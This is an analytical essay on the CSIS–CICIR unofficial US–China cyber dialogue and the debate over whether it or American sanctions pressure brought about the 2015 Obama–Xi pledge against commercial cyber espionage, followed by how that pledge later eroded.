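# The CSIS–CICIR cyber dialogue and its use as a model for US–China talks on AI

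## What the CSIS–CICIR dialogue was and how it worked

The CSIS–CICIR dialogue was a series of unofficial meetings on cybersecurity between a think tank in Washington (CSIS) and one in Beijing (CICIR). The meetings began in December 2009, and serving officials from both governments attended. Some people credit the dialogue with preparing the agreement of September 2015, in which Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets. If they are right, unofficial talks may also lead to a US–China agreement on artificial intelligence (AI).

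Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that cooperation between rivals typically begins with sustained dialogue, in which the two sides work out which interests they share. They cite American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety during the Cold War. American and Chinese scientists already hold unofficial talks on AI through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where they have issued joint statements about the technology's risks. The cyber talks are an older example of unofficial dialogue, and they may help explain an agreement between the two countries' presidents.

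### Tracks of diplomacy and kinds of espionage

Diplomats classify talks by who attends and in what capacity. Track 1 means official talks between governments. Track 2 means unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and other private experts, who can commit only themselves. In Track 1.5, serving officials join the private experts but do not formally represent their governments, so they can float or hear ideas without binding their ministries. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) took Pentagon and State Department officials to Track 1.5 meetings in Beijing in June 2013 and said it aimed to get quickly past intractable official statements.

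*Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calls the CSIS–CICIR meetings Track 2 in a heading. It adds that Track 1.5 may be more accurate because so many officials had joined over the years.

The American grievance behind the talks was commercial cyber espionage, meaning hacking to steal business secrets for the benefit of companies. American officials distinguish this from national security spying, which targets governments, armed forces and arms makers. The United States does that kind of spying itself and regards it as legitimate, even if unwelcome when Americans are the victims. Harold and colleagues point out that anyone who insists on this distinction must also accept as legitimate some of China's most alarming suspected intrusions, including those into the US government's Office of Personnel Management and the plants that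 build the F-35 fighter.

It is also hard to draw the line between spying for national security and other spying. Chinese hackers apparently broke into the *New York Times* because one of its reporters had written about the wealth of Prime Minister Wen Jiabao's family. A government that fears unrest over corruption may consider that a matter of national security, though Americans do not. American criminal law does not make this distinction, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 treats a break-in at a company the same as one at the Pentagon. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, disclosed large-scale American spying. According to Harold and colleagues, Washington then found it harder to persuade other states that the distinction mattered.

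### The institutes and their delegations

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) is a think tank in Washington. James Lewis, who led its side of the talks, had worked at the departments of State and Commerce. He was also rapporteur for the 2010, 2013 and 2015 sessions of the United Nations expert group on information security, according to his biography at the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. His role in both the unofficial talks and the UN group makes it harder to tell which of the two a given idea passed through.

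CICIR, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, is a state think tank in Beijing with ties to Chinese intelligence. Aftergood (2011), in *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center*, quoted a US government profile that called it "affiliated with China's top intelligence agency" and noted that Chinese media rarely acknowledge this. CSIS describes CICIR as a top think tank under the Ministry of State Security (MSS), with significant influence on how the leadership thinks about foreign policy. The MSS and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) are the two Chinese bodies that Americans most often accuse of hacking. Talking to an arm of the MSS was therefore a drawback for the American delegation, but it probably gave their words a better chance of reaching people who mattered.

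Harold and colleagues write that China proposed the talks in 2009 to counter growing American complaints about cyber espionage. The Chinese they interviewed in Beijing in May 2015 saw cyber talks more as a way to soothe American irritation than to achieve anything specific. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, attended several sessions and read China's motives more generously. He told Lemos (2012), in *U.S., China Talks Address Cyber-Weapons, Not Cyber-Spying*, that the size of the Chinese delegation suggested a country that felt increasingly vulnerable. Both motives could have been at work. American ambitions were limited too. Breaking Defense reported that Lewis told a House subcommittee that a treaty was out of reach, but that agreement was possible on norms and on confidence-building measures, which are steps such as hotlines that lower the risk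 of one side misreading the other.

The clearest public list of participants is from the fourth session, which CICIR hosted in Beijing on 30 and 31 May 2011. According to CSIS (2011), the American delegation combined academic and technical experts with representatives of the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. The Chinese delegation included CICIR staff and representatives of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the PLA, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. CSIS gave neither names nor ranks, so the list doesn't show how directly the participants were involved in making decisions.

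In the Guardian interview behind the Mail & Guardian's *US and China engage in cyber war games* (2012), Lewis said that officials "start out as observers and become participants", and that CSIS coordinated its exercises with the State and Defense departments. He thought the officials in Beijing who favoured cooperation were weaker than those who favoured conflict.

China-US Focus lists the University of California at San Diego and the EastWest Institute among the other organisers of informal cyber dialogues in the years before 2013. Officials in both capitals therefore had several unofficial sources of ideas, so a proposal that surfaced later in official talks did not necessarily come from the CSIS–CICIR dialogue.

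### The sessions from 2009 to 2017

The first session took place in Washington in December 2009. Harold and colleagues give the 2009 date, as does a 2012 joint statement by the two institutes, though CSIS's page about the 2011 meeting dates the launch to 2010. The institutes then took turns as hosts, meeting in Beijing in spring or summer and in Washington in early winter. By June 2012 they had counted six formal meetings and several informal discussions. The eighth formal meeting was in May 2013.

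The series then stopped for 21 months. Harold and colleagues attribute the gap to the opening of an official working group on cyber issues between the two governments in 2013 and its collapse after China walked out in 2014. The ninth session took place in Washington in February 2015 and the tenth in Beijing in January 2017. Another followed in November 2017, the first since Donald Trump had become president.

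The institutes held only one formal session in the more than two years between their May 2013 session and the 2015 agreement. If the talks did prepare the agreement, as has been claimed, their influence must have come mainly from groundwork that participants had laid by the spring of 2013, or from informal contacts that left little public record.

It is unclear when the series ended, or whether it did. The November 2017 session is the last with a public account. An undated biography in The National Interest, *James A. Lewis*, says Lewis leads the dialogue, but this is weak evidence of later meetings because such biographies often go years without revision.

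### How a session ran

The talks were off the record. Participants could describe what they had heard but could not identify the speaker or the speaker's organisation, and Segal kept to that rule in his accounts. In CFR's *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (2017), he added that the Chinese participants did not speak as official representatives and disagreed among themselves. The rule made it easier to speak candidly, but it also means that most of the public record comes from Americans and that Chinese reasoning is available largely second-hand.

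The agenda changed slowly. By 2011 the two sides had covered cooperative security measures, the governance of cyberspace, sovereignty and national responsibility, norms, and the use of force. In November 2017 they discussed sovereignty, ways to counter attacks, military policy, and the state of the relationship.

Some sessions also included scenario exercises, which briefly made the talks known in the press as "war games". The Guardian story described two, held in Beijing in June 2011 and in Washington that December. In the first, each side had to say what it would do if it were hit by a sophisticated computer virus like Stuxnet, which disabled centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In the second, each had to say how it would react if it knew the other side was behind the attack. Lewis said the first exercise "went well, the second one not so well".

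Segal objects that the label "war games" was inaccurate. He says the two sides discussed how they might respond to certain kinds of attack, and what cooperation and communication they would expect from other states. Lewis had used the phrase in the Guardian interview, but the accounts agree that participants described their reactions and nobody simulated an attack. The Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals* describes a similar exercise with a different Chinese partner, about a fictitious third party's attack on critical infrastructure. It is easier for two sides to discuss a third party than each other, and Lewis's verdict on his two exercises is consistent with that.

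### What each side argued

Harold and colleagues found more continuity than change over the first nine sessions, with the two sides mostly saying in 2015 what they had said in 2009. This suggests that the talks did not win Chinese participants over to the American view. Each government may still have learned from them what the other would and would not accept.

The Chinese held throughout that sovereignty entitles a state to control the information that reaches its people. In their view, security covers content that might unsettle the country as well as the computers and networks that concerned the Americans. Staff of the USCC judged that Beijing would not compromise, because it considered control of information critical to the Communist Party's hold on power. The dispute focused on the International Code of Conduct for Information Security, a set of norms that China had circulated at the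 United Nations with Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. According to Segal's *U.S. and China in Cyberspace*, the Chinese complained at the June 2012 session that Washington had called for joint work on norms but had not responded when it received a proposal. Lemos writes that the Americans did not respond because the code would have weakened their dominant position in managing the internet and could have let governments treat censorship as a matter of security.

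That dominance was itself a Chinese grievance. Chinese participants argued that a country in such a strong position had no grounds for complaining about cyberattacks, and they came with examples:

- Computers in the United States housed China's credit card and airline reservation systems.
- Chinese offices ran on Microsoft software, and a Microsoft upgrade in 2008 had turned many Chinese screens dark.
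- In 2012 Microsoft had persuaded an American court to shut down a Chinese website.
- American companies held vast amounts of personal data on Chinese users, which the US government might obtain by subpoena.

Some of this was based on a misunderstanding. Harold and colleagues note that the Chinese assumed the US government controlled the bodies running domains such as .com and .org because those bodies were in the United States. One delegate at the ninth session put the underlying complaint more simply, saying that the United States was the only country nobody could effectively sanction.

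The two sides disagreed about attribution, which means establishing who carried out a cyberattack. The Americans believed they could do it and claimed a right to respond to attacks. The Chinese could not do it well, so they distrusted both the American findings and the right to respond that Washington based on them. In January 2017 they were unconvinced by the American case that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, though some were interested in having a neutral third party investigate such incidents. Segal suspected that their skepticism was partly tactical, since Beijing benefits when others doubt Washington's ability to identify attackers.

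On military use, the Chinese cited Stuxnet and the creation of US Cyber Command as proof that the United States was militarising cyberspace, and said that China had shown its peaceful intentions by announcing no equivalent command. The Americans replied that Cyber Command existed mainly to defend American networks. Segal observed that the Chinese gave at least as much weight to capabilities as to declared intent. They tended to approach the subject as arms control, asking what counts as a cyberweapon and whether states should ban weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilian ones. They said little about their own forces. When American participants asked for more openness in 2012, the Chinese replied that openness is hard for the weaker side. Segal (2017) recounts in *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations* that the Chinese would not discuss military cyber operations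 at the November 2017 session. When the Americans asked about articles by Chinese defence analysts, the Chinese advised them to keep to official documents, which in Segal's judgement offer no guidance on the matter.

The two sides exchanged the least on espionage. Harold and colleagues report that the Chinese participants understood why commercial cyber espionage angered the Americans, but refused to say whether it was legitimate in a world where states routinely spy for national security. Many instead spoke of mutual trust, and argued that the United States should show that it considered China trustworthy and stop accusing it of cybercrime.

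### The joint statement of June 2012

CSIS and CICIR published one summary of their positions, a joint statement in Chinese and English in June 2012. In its introduction, which Rosenzweig quotes in *US-China Cyber Dialogue*, they said they aimed to reduce misperceptions, make each country's authorities and approach to cybersecurity clearer to the other, and find areas for cooperation, including confidence-building measures and agreed norms. Misperception was a real problem. Segal met at least one Chinese analyst who believed that everything in American newspapers was official policy. As evidence of American attacks, the analyst cited a story that the State Department had hacked al-Qaeda websites in Yemen, although the department had actually bought advertisements.

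The institutes divided their conclusions into "Areas of General Agreement" and "Unresolved Areas". Lemos, who drew on a summary of the June meeting and an interview with Segal, reported both sides agreed that restricting the use of cyberweapons and cooperating more closely to secure cyberspace would serve their countries' interests. Both also acknowledged significant hurdles. They had also discussed how to communicate better in a crisis and reduce the risk of attacks by third parties.

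The dialogue left many disagreements unresolved. The Americans wanted China to crack down on the theft of intellectual property, while the Chinese wanted the United States to give up some of its control of the internet and stop militarising cyberspace. Each side feared that the other might plant hidden access in products for critical infrastructure, and neither had an easy remedy. Segal thought crisis communication was an easier problem, but it ran into domestic obstacles in China, and the participants could not agree how many hotlines already linked the two countries. There were at least two, neither of which worked in the American view.

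In their introduction, the institutes also wrote that their agreements had "directly promoted cybersecurity cooperation between the two countries". This was their own assessment, made three years before Obama and Xi reached their agreement. In June 2012 they had not agreed to limit espionage of any kind.

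## Whether the talks or American pressure produced the 2015 agreement

On 25 September 2015, three years after the institutes published their joint statement, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only when the intent is to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It does not cover spying for national security or, as Harold and colleagues point out, spying on companies when the results do not go to commercial firms.

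Two American cabinet members described the supporting commitments in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement by Attorney General Loretta E. Lynch*. Each government would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet to check that this was happening, and a hotline would handle urgent problems that other channels had not resolved. The two governments also agreed to form a group of senior experts on norms of state behaviour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015). The group first met in May 2016. The EastWest Institute's *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?* called the promise that ministers would meet in 2015 the most measurable commitment. Hackett's *China and the U.S. are an Unlikely Duo to Combat Cybercrime* (2015) reported that they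 met on 1 December.

The pledge on commercial cyber espionage was the surprising part of the agreement because, according to Burke (2021) in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, no Chinese leader had previously recognised the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and hacking for national security. In November 2015 the G20 leaders adopted nearly the same words at their summit in Antalya, Turkey. They declared that "no country should conduct or support" such theft, and left out the word "knowingly", which had qualified the US–China pledge. Burke doubts that the G20 would have gone so far if Washington and Beijing had not settled the matter first.

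### From the Mandiant report to the summit

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published evidence linking PLA Unit 61398 to more than 100 intrusions across 20 sectors of the American economy. Harold and colleagues call this the first public argument that the Chinese government, and not just freelance hackers, was responsible for commercial cyber espionage. Chinese officials had often said that they could not police 600 million internet users, but that explanation hardly applied to their own soldiers.

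In 2013 the two governments set up an official Cyber Working Group. Obama planned to press Xi on hacking at their June summit at Sunnylands, California. Two days before it began, the Guardian published the first story based on Snowden's documents, and Obama arrived on the defensive, according to Brookings' *A new type of cyber relations?*. The working group and the American complaints both continued. That December, American officials gave Chinese officials a non-paper, an informal diplomatic document stating a position. It discussed sanctions, indictments and other measures if matters did not improve, Lewis wrote in CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement*.

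In May 2014, the Justice Department indicted five PLA officers on charges of hacking five companies and a trade union, the United Steelworkers. Every victim was either a partner of Chinese firms or their opponent in a trade dispute. The officers had allegedly taken information such as costs, internal emails and legal correspondence, but there was little sign that they had stolen technology. China withdrew from the Cyber Working Group in protest. Austin (2014), in *Cyber Détente is Possible*, blamed the breakdown entirely on the indictments and quoted a *New York Times* editorial that called them "pointless and perhaps counterproductive".

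In April 2015 Obama signed an executive order that allowed the government to freeze the property of people involved in significant malicious cyber activity. The order followed a North Korean attack on Sony Pictures, but the Chinese seem to have taken it as aimed at them. Two months later, news broke that hackers had stolen millions of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China. The theft strained that June's Strategic and Economic Dialogue, a regular meeting of senior officials from the two governments. Segal's *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?* reports that the meeting produced 127 listed outcomes but no cyber agreement. Secretary of State John Kerry said the two sides would work on a code of conduct but gave no details.

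On 30 August the *Washington Post* reported that the White House was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals that had benefited from stolen trade secrets. Pacific Forum (2016) describes the leak as timed to force action before Xi's state visit in September. National Security Adviser Susan Rice had visited Beijing in late August and had apparently delivered her own warning.

Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington from 9 to 12 September. Meng brought officials from the Ministry of Public Security, the MSS, the Ministry of Justice and the Cyberspace Administration, The Diplomat (2015) reported. The delegation met officials from the Treasury, the FBI and the intelligence agencies, according to the White House account in The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting*. An all-night session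 produced "substantial agreement", according to an anonymous official quoted in the *Washington Post* and cited by Fortune (2015). The Chinese news agency Xinhua spoke of an "important consensus" on cybercrime, according to China Daily's *China, US gradually move to manage cyber dispute* (2015).

Despite the consensus, Lewis writes, there was still no deal two days before the presidents met. On 16 September Obama had called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop". The following week Xi told an audience in Seattle that commercial theft and the hacking of government networks were both crimes. The statement sounded conciliatory, but it again treated the two kinds of hacking alike, when Washington wanted them kept separate.

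### The case for the talks

The case that the talks produced the agreement begins with a speech Lewis gave at CICIR in May 2010, when the dialogue was months old. He distinguished economic espionage from the ordinary spying that states do on one another. Xi accepted that distinction five years later. CICIR's ties to the MSS made it a good place to introduce the idea.

The dialogue also included some of the institutions that later negotiated the agreement. The Ministry of Public Security had sent representatives to the 2011 session in Beijing, and its officials came to Washington with Meng. It is unclear whether any individual took part in both. Still, the final negotiations took only a few days, and it is easier to agree on wording that quickly when both sides have argued about its meaning for years.

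The timing also supports the case for the talks. The institutes met in February 2015, when the Cyber Working Group had been closed for nine months. Their talks let American and Chinese officials discuss cybersecurity without China having to back down over the indictments. But by June, as Segal noted at the time, officials were also discussing the subject on the margins of other meetings.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts had absorbed the American argument by then. When Harold and colleagues explained the distinction between commercial espionage and spying for national security to officials, officers and scholars in Beijing in May 2015, most did not contest it and a couple seemed to agree. Only one flatly denied that China engaged in commercial cyber espionage, and another argued that spying for national security was the less desirable of the two. Some also suggested getting around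 the indictments by opening a new official forum under a different name. The governments did something very similar in September. When the new experts' group met in 2016, a State Department spokeswoman stressed that it had "different people, different scope" from the old working group, Defense Daily reported.

This is probably the best sign that unofficial conversations could bring out a workable idea before officials adopted it. But these were research interviews held outside the dialogue, and renaming a forum is a simple enough idea that diplomats could have thought of it themselves.

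Those who credit unofficial talks do so in broad terms, and some of them had helped to run such talks. CSIS and CICIR praised their own work in 2012, three years before the agreement. Austin, who worked at the EastWest Institute, another organiser of such talks, listed the informal dialogues among several developments that preceded the official talks of 2013, along with a decade of work at the United Nations and a 2011 understanding between the presidents. He was writing in July 2014, so he was explaining the origins of the Cyber Working Group, not the 2015 agreement. EU Cyber Direct's *Quiet Conversations*, a review of a decade of unofficial cyber diplomacy, concludes that such talks often served as bridges to official ones, "at times contributing to tangible policy outcomes". This judgement about the whole field makes the claim about CSIS and CICIR plausible but is not evidence for it.

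Participants in the dialogue were more reserved about its influence. Lewis, who led the American side and had the best reason to claim credit, does not mention the dialogue in his 2015 commentary on the agreement. He may have been discreet because the talks were off the record. He was also urging Washington to keep sanctions available, which gave him a reason to emphasise them. Segal defended the value of the talks in a CFR article after the January 2017 session, but he did not credit them with the agreement. His concrete example was an email channel that the two governments had set up through their official dialogue.

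### The case for pressure

Lewis and Segal both credited American threats. In his CSIS commentary, Lewis wrote that threatening sanctions "played a key part in moving China" and that the indictments had had a powerful effect, although many Americans had dismissed them because the five officers would never stand trial. Segal wrote in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* that the threat "seemed to have worked." Both men had attended the dialogue for years, and giving the talks more credit would have reflected well on them, so their judgement deserves more weight than a similar one from someone who had never believed in the talks.

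Harold and colleagues had also taken part, and the lack of movement they saw over nine rounds, including on commercial cyber espionage, supports the same conclusion. The ninth round took place in February 2015, and Xi renounced commercial cyber espionage seven months later. The sanctions order, the discovery of the personnel records theft and the August leak all came between those two events.

The unchanged positions show that the dialogue did not produce an agreement of its own, but they are weaker evidence about what CICIR reported to the leadership. The Chinese participants had no authority to concede anything during the talks. They could have repeated the official line to the Americans while telling their superiors that the American demand was serious and limited.

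The terms of the agreement also suggest pressure. They look more like a Chinese concession than the bargain that a long exchange of views might have led to, with each side giving something up. According to Lewis, Washington got almost everything it wanted except regular talks between the two militaries. Harold and colleagues found no evidence of an American concession in return, and the Chinese they had interviewed in May could not name anything substantial that China wanted in exchange. Jack Goldsmith, a former assistant attorney general, speculated that the United States might have quietly agreed to stop undermining China's internet censorship.

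Lewis describes how the threat became believable. After the Sony attack, the United States deliberately revealed how much better it had become at identifying hackers, which made it harder for China to defend itself by questioning attribution. The later theft from the Office of Personnel Management angered American officials, even though it was legitimate spying by Washington's own distinction. Sanctions were a middle option in their internal debates about a response, and a few Chinese officials told the Americans that they feared retaliation. According to Segal, Chinese participants were still angry about the indictments at the dialogue's session in November 2017.

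Meng's trip is the most direct sign of Chinese concern. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, told The Daily Beast that it showed the Chinese were "desperate to avoid cybersanctions". Samm Sacks, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought Beijing had understood that Obama would let the state visit go badly to make his point.

There are good reasons not to credit the agreement to American pressure alone. For sixteen months after the indictments, the visible result was that China had left the official talks. Lewis argues that the indictments worked but that Washington waited too long to follow them up. He may be right, but a supporter of pressure would say the same about any threat that had not yet succeeded.

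The effect of the sanctions threat is hard to separate from that of the state visit. Xi wanted a dignified reception in Washington, and sanctions in the week of his arrival would have ruined it. The same threat in an ordinary month might have achieved much less. Chinese officials were also worried about the effects of the dispute well before the August 2015 leak, and Lewis told a House committee in July 2013 that they were concerned about disputes over cybersecurity (*Cyber Espionage and the Theft of U.S. Intellectual Property and Technology*, 2013). Harold and colleagues allow that Xi may have acted to protect the wider relationship and seen sanctions as only one of the risks.

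Xi may also have had reasons that had little to do with the talks or the threats. Lewis describes local PLA units that stole commercial secrets and sold them to Chinese companies for cash or favours. A ban on commercial cyber espionage would cut off that income, which suited Xi's campaign against corruption and his plans to modernise the military. Burke reports a similar argument that the pledge sped up an existing effort to clean up the PLA and make Chinese hacking more sophisticated and less conspicuous. Harold and colleagues add that stolen technology may have been disappointing in practice, and that Beijing may have wanted more authority over freelance hackers who could turn on Chinese targets.

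Xi could also make the concession without losing face, because China had never admitted to commercial cyber espionage or officially defended it. If he already saw some benefit in renouncing it, a moderate threat may have been enough to persuade him.

### Whether the talks supplied the words and pressure the motive

The two explanations could both be partly right, in that the talks gave the Chinese the idea and the wording, and the threat of sanctions gave them a reason to accept. Lewis's description of American strategy as "pressure and accommodation" seems to support this, but he was describing government policy. His example is the non-paper of December 2013, which officials delivered and which combined the American complaint with a list of possible penalties.

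The claim about wording is the weakest part of the compromise. Harold and colleagues describe Xi as accepting American formulations, and the institutes had published no common text on espionage that negotiators could have borrowed from. Lewis writes that until the summit China had "walled off" espionage from the bilateral dialogue on cybersecurity. He may mean only the official dialogue, but the Chinese participants in the unofficial one would not discuss the legitimacy of commercial cyber espionage either.

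The dialogue could have helped Chinese officials see that Washington was asking for something narrow. By 2015 the Chinese participants knew what Americans meant by the distinction and why they cared about it, even though they would not endorse it. But American officials had made the same complaint many times through their own channels, including at Sunnylands, so Chinese leaders would have heard it without the dialogue.

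Other unofficial talks could also have contributed. Austin recounts that in 2012 the EastWest Institute recommended bringing China into a round-the-clock network of contacts for high-tech crime. The 2015 commitments on requests for assistance and a hotline are closer to that proposal than to anything the CSIS–CICIR dialogue is known to have produced on espionage. But CSIS and CICIR had also discussed crisis hotlines, so the idea may not have come from EastWest. Several groups were recommending similar things to the same officials, which makes it difficult to trace a commitment to one set of meetings.

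The available evidence favours American pressure as the explanation for the agreement's timing. The state visit made the threat stronger, and Xi's domestic interests may have made it easier for him to agree. The dialogue may have made the American demand more familiar, but it is hard to argue that it was necessary, because the official channels carried the same message, or sufficient, because more than five years of meetings had produced no such pledge.

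Nearly all of this testimony comes from Americans, who could observe what their government did but had to infer why Xi responded. Chinese records would be the best test. The case for the talks would be much stronger if CICIR's reports to the leadership recommended accepting the distinction before the summer of 2015 and Meng's instructions drew on those reports. Records showing that the leadership first considered the concession after the August leak would support the case for pressure. Orders to PLA units to stop selling secrets would point to domestic motives if they were issued before anyone in Washington had threatened sanctions.

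Memoirs and drafts from the negotiators might help explain the agreement's wording by showing who wrote the key sentence, whether the Chinese side needed it explained, and whether anyone in the negotiations mentioned what they had heard at CSIS or CICIR. Negotiators tend to remember their own part as decisive, so an account from one side would need support from the other.

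## How far the 2015 agreement held and why it eroded

Chinese hacking of American companies fell sharply in the years around the 2015 agreement, but the fall began more than a year before Obama and Xi met, so the agreement cannot have started it. In mid-2018 some American specialists still thought China was broadly keeping its promise. By the end of that year the US government was openly accusing China of breaking it.

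### The fall in hacking

The best-known figures come from FireEye, an American security company that had bought Mandiant. In the years before the agreement, FireEye investigated an average of 35 cases a month of Chinese espionage against its corporate clients. Its chief technology officer, Grady Summers, said the number had since fallen to between three and ten a month, according to Nextgov's *US-China Cyber Dialogue to Continue Under Trump*. He added that Chinese commercial hacking was still high in Europe and had risen in Asia.

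FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which tracks intrusions month by month, dates the start of the decline in suspected Chinese hacking to mid-2014, before the agreement. A simple before-and-after comparison misses this and makes the agreement look like the turning point. FireEye reviewed 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests, and identified 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. It documented more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). FireEye also saw a further drop just before Xi's state visit, and thought China might have reduced its hacking then to avoid bad publicity.

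The Justice Department had charged the five PLA officers in May 2014. The Diplomat's *US, China Open New High-Level Cyber Talks* cites American officials who told the *Washington Post* in late 2015 that the PLA had largely withdrawn from commercial hacking after the charges. If the officials were right, the indictments had more effect than was apparent at the time.

Xi's reforms are another possible explanation for the decline. He had been cracking down since 2012 on officials and officers who used state resources for their own ends, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new leading group on internet security. His reorganisation of the PLA's cyber forces came at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline. FireEye attributed the decline to the reforms, public exposure and American pressure together, and did not estimate how much each had contributed.

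Commercial hacking continued outside the PLA. Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike said in late 2015 that most of the intrusions his company saw came from groups it linked to the MSS or its contractors. This counts against the view that the CSIS–CICIR dialogue changed Chinese behaviour, because CICIR belongs to the MSS. That ministry should have heard the American argument most directly, yet the PLA, the target of the indictments, cut back first. However, CICIR's analysts may have had no influence over the ministry's hackers.

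The US counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, said in November 2015 that he had seen "no indication" that anything had changed, and that 90 percent of the foreign espionage attempts reported by American companies had links to China. This was less than two months after the summit, which was early to judge. His remark also conflicts less with FireEye's figures than it seems to, because much of the decline FireEye measured happened before the agreement.

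FireEye's data have several weaknesses:

- The company sees mainly what happens to its customers, and it acknowledged that its view varied from region to region.
- Victims often discover intrusions late. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the recent counts might rise as companies called FireEye in about hacks that had begun months or years earlier.
- Hackers may have become harder to detect. Segal raised this possibility in a 2016 essay published by ORF, an Indian think tank.
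- The count covers break-ins at public and private organisations for any purpose. The 90 percent fall in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) is therefore a fall in all detected intrusions, and commercial theft may have fallen by more or less than that.

There are also reasons to believe the decline was real. A security company gains little by reporting that a threat has shrunk, and FireEye cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast that summer, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. John Carlin, the assistant attorney general for national security, agreed that Chinese attacks had become fewer but more focused. Still, the Obama administration would not certify that China was complying. "We are still doing an assessment," an official said in June 2016, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage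 Plummets in the US*.

The intrusions that FireEye saw after the agreement were hard to classify. In the spring of 2016, three groups broke into four companies involved in making semiconductors, but FireEye did not see them take any data. At an American technology company, hackers gathered files on navigation software and seemed to be preparing to take them. Such software has both civilian and military uses, so the intrusion could have been commercial espionage or spying for national security.

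### What the follow-up meetings did

Ministers from the two countries held three rounds of talks under the agreement, in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. At the first, they settled guidelines for asking each other for help with cybercrime. Officials held a joint tabletop exercise in April 2016. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016), the two sides approved a work plan for the hotline in June and promised to prioritize cooperation against commercial theft, child pornography, terrorist use of the internet, email fraud and online firearms trafficking. China's Ministry of Public Security announced in August that the hotline was running.

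Both sides repeated the pledge against commercial theft at the third round of talks, a month before Obama left office. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) also lists plans to share malware samples, continue a joint status report on criminal cases, and meet again in 2017.

The two governments needed almost nine months to set up a shared email address for reporting incidents, which some observers mocked. By January 2017, however, the Chinese said the address had handled more than 2,000 incidents. CFR reported that these mainly concerned botnets (networks of hijacked computers), counterfeit websites and weaknesses in websites. This was useful police work, and relatively easy to agree on because neither government had a reason to protect the culprits.

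Commercial espionage by the state was much harder to handle in this way. The ministers had no agreed way to decide whether an intrusion broke the pledge, and no right to inspect anything. The *Washington Post* reported in autumn 2015 that China had arrested hackers at the US government's request, but US officials did not confirm the arrests and the Chinese press did not cover them.

Trump and Xi kept cybersecurity on the official agenda in April 2017 by making it, together with law enforcement, one of four strands of a new Comprehensive Dialogue. The official talks seem to have lapsed within about a year. In mid-2018, Chinese officials told Lewis that senior Americans were interested in resuming them.

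### From a mild warning to an official accusation

Segal thought the news about the agreement was good until October 2017, when reports suggested that Chinese hackers were pursuing dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, as well as some civil society groups. At the CSIS–CICIR session the following month, the American side expressed concern about "backsliding" and asked Beijing to respect the spirit of the agreement as well as its letter. Segal took this as a mild warning and heard no Chinese reply. The unofficial setting allowed the Americans to complain without formally accusing China of a breach.

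Washington made its complaint public in March 2018, when the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) concluded that China conducted and supported hacking of American companies to obtain trade secrets. USTR had investigated China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to unfair practices. That summer the United States imposed tariffs on about \$50 billion of Chinese imports.

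Several people who knew the agreement well were unconvinced by the USTR's claim that China had violated it. Lewis said that "most people think" it was holding (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, said that the USTR report did not clearly establish a violation. The report's only specific example from after 2015 was the indictment of a Chinese technology company, and Painter wanted to know whether the state had been behind the hacking. The State Department cited no breach. Both men had reasons to defend the agreement, since Painter had worked on cyber policy in the government that negotiated it and Lewis had spent years promoting dialogue. The USTR also had a reason to allege violations, because it was making a case for tariffs.

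Evidence of renewed hacking grew over the following months. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) cites CrowdStrike, which saw Chinese state hacking increase in pace and volume, and FireEye, which saw dormant groups become active again. It also quotes Attorney General Jeff Sessions, who said on 1 November that China had obviously not kept its commitment. Robert Joyce of the National Security Agency described a resurgence over the previous year.

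Some of the other evidence in the update is weaker. One survey found that 68 percent of specialists who respond to break-ins named China as the source of attacks, but this is their opinion and doesn't show what the hackers wanted. The update also describes an October 2018 indictment over the theft of plans for a jet engine while a Chinese state-owned company was trying to develop its own. The commercial motive is clear enough, but the alleged campaign lasted at least five years, so it began well before the agreement.

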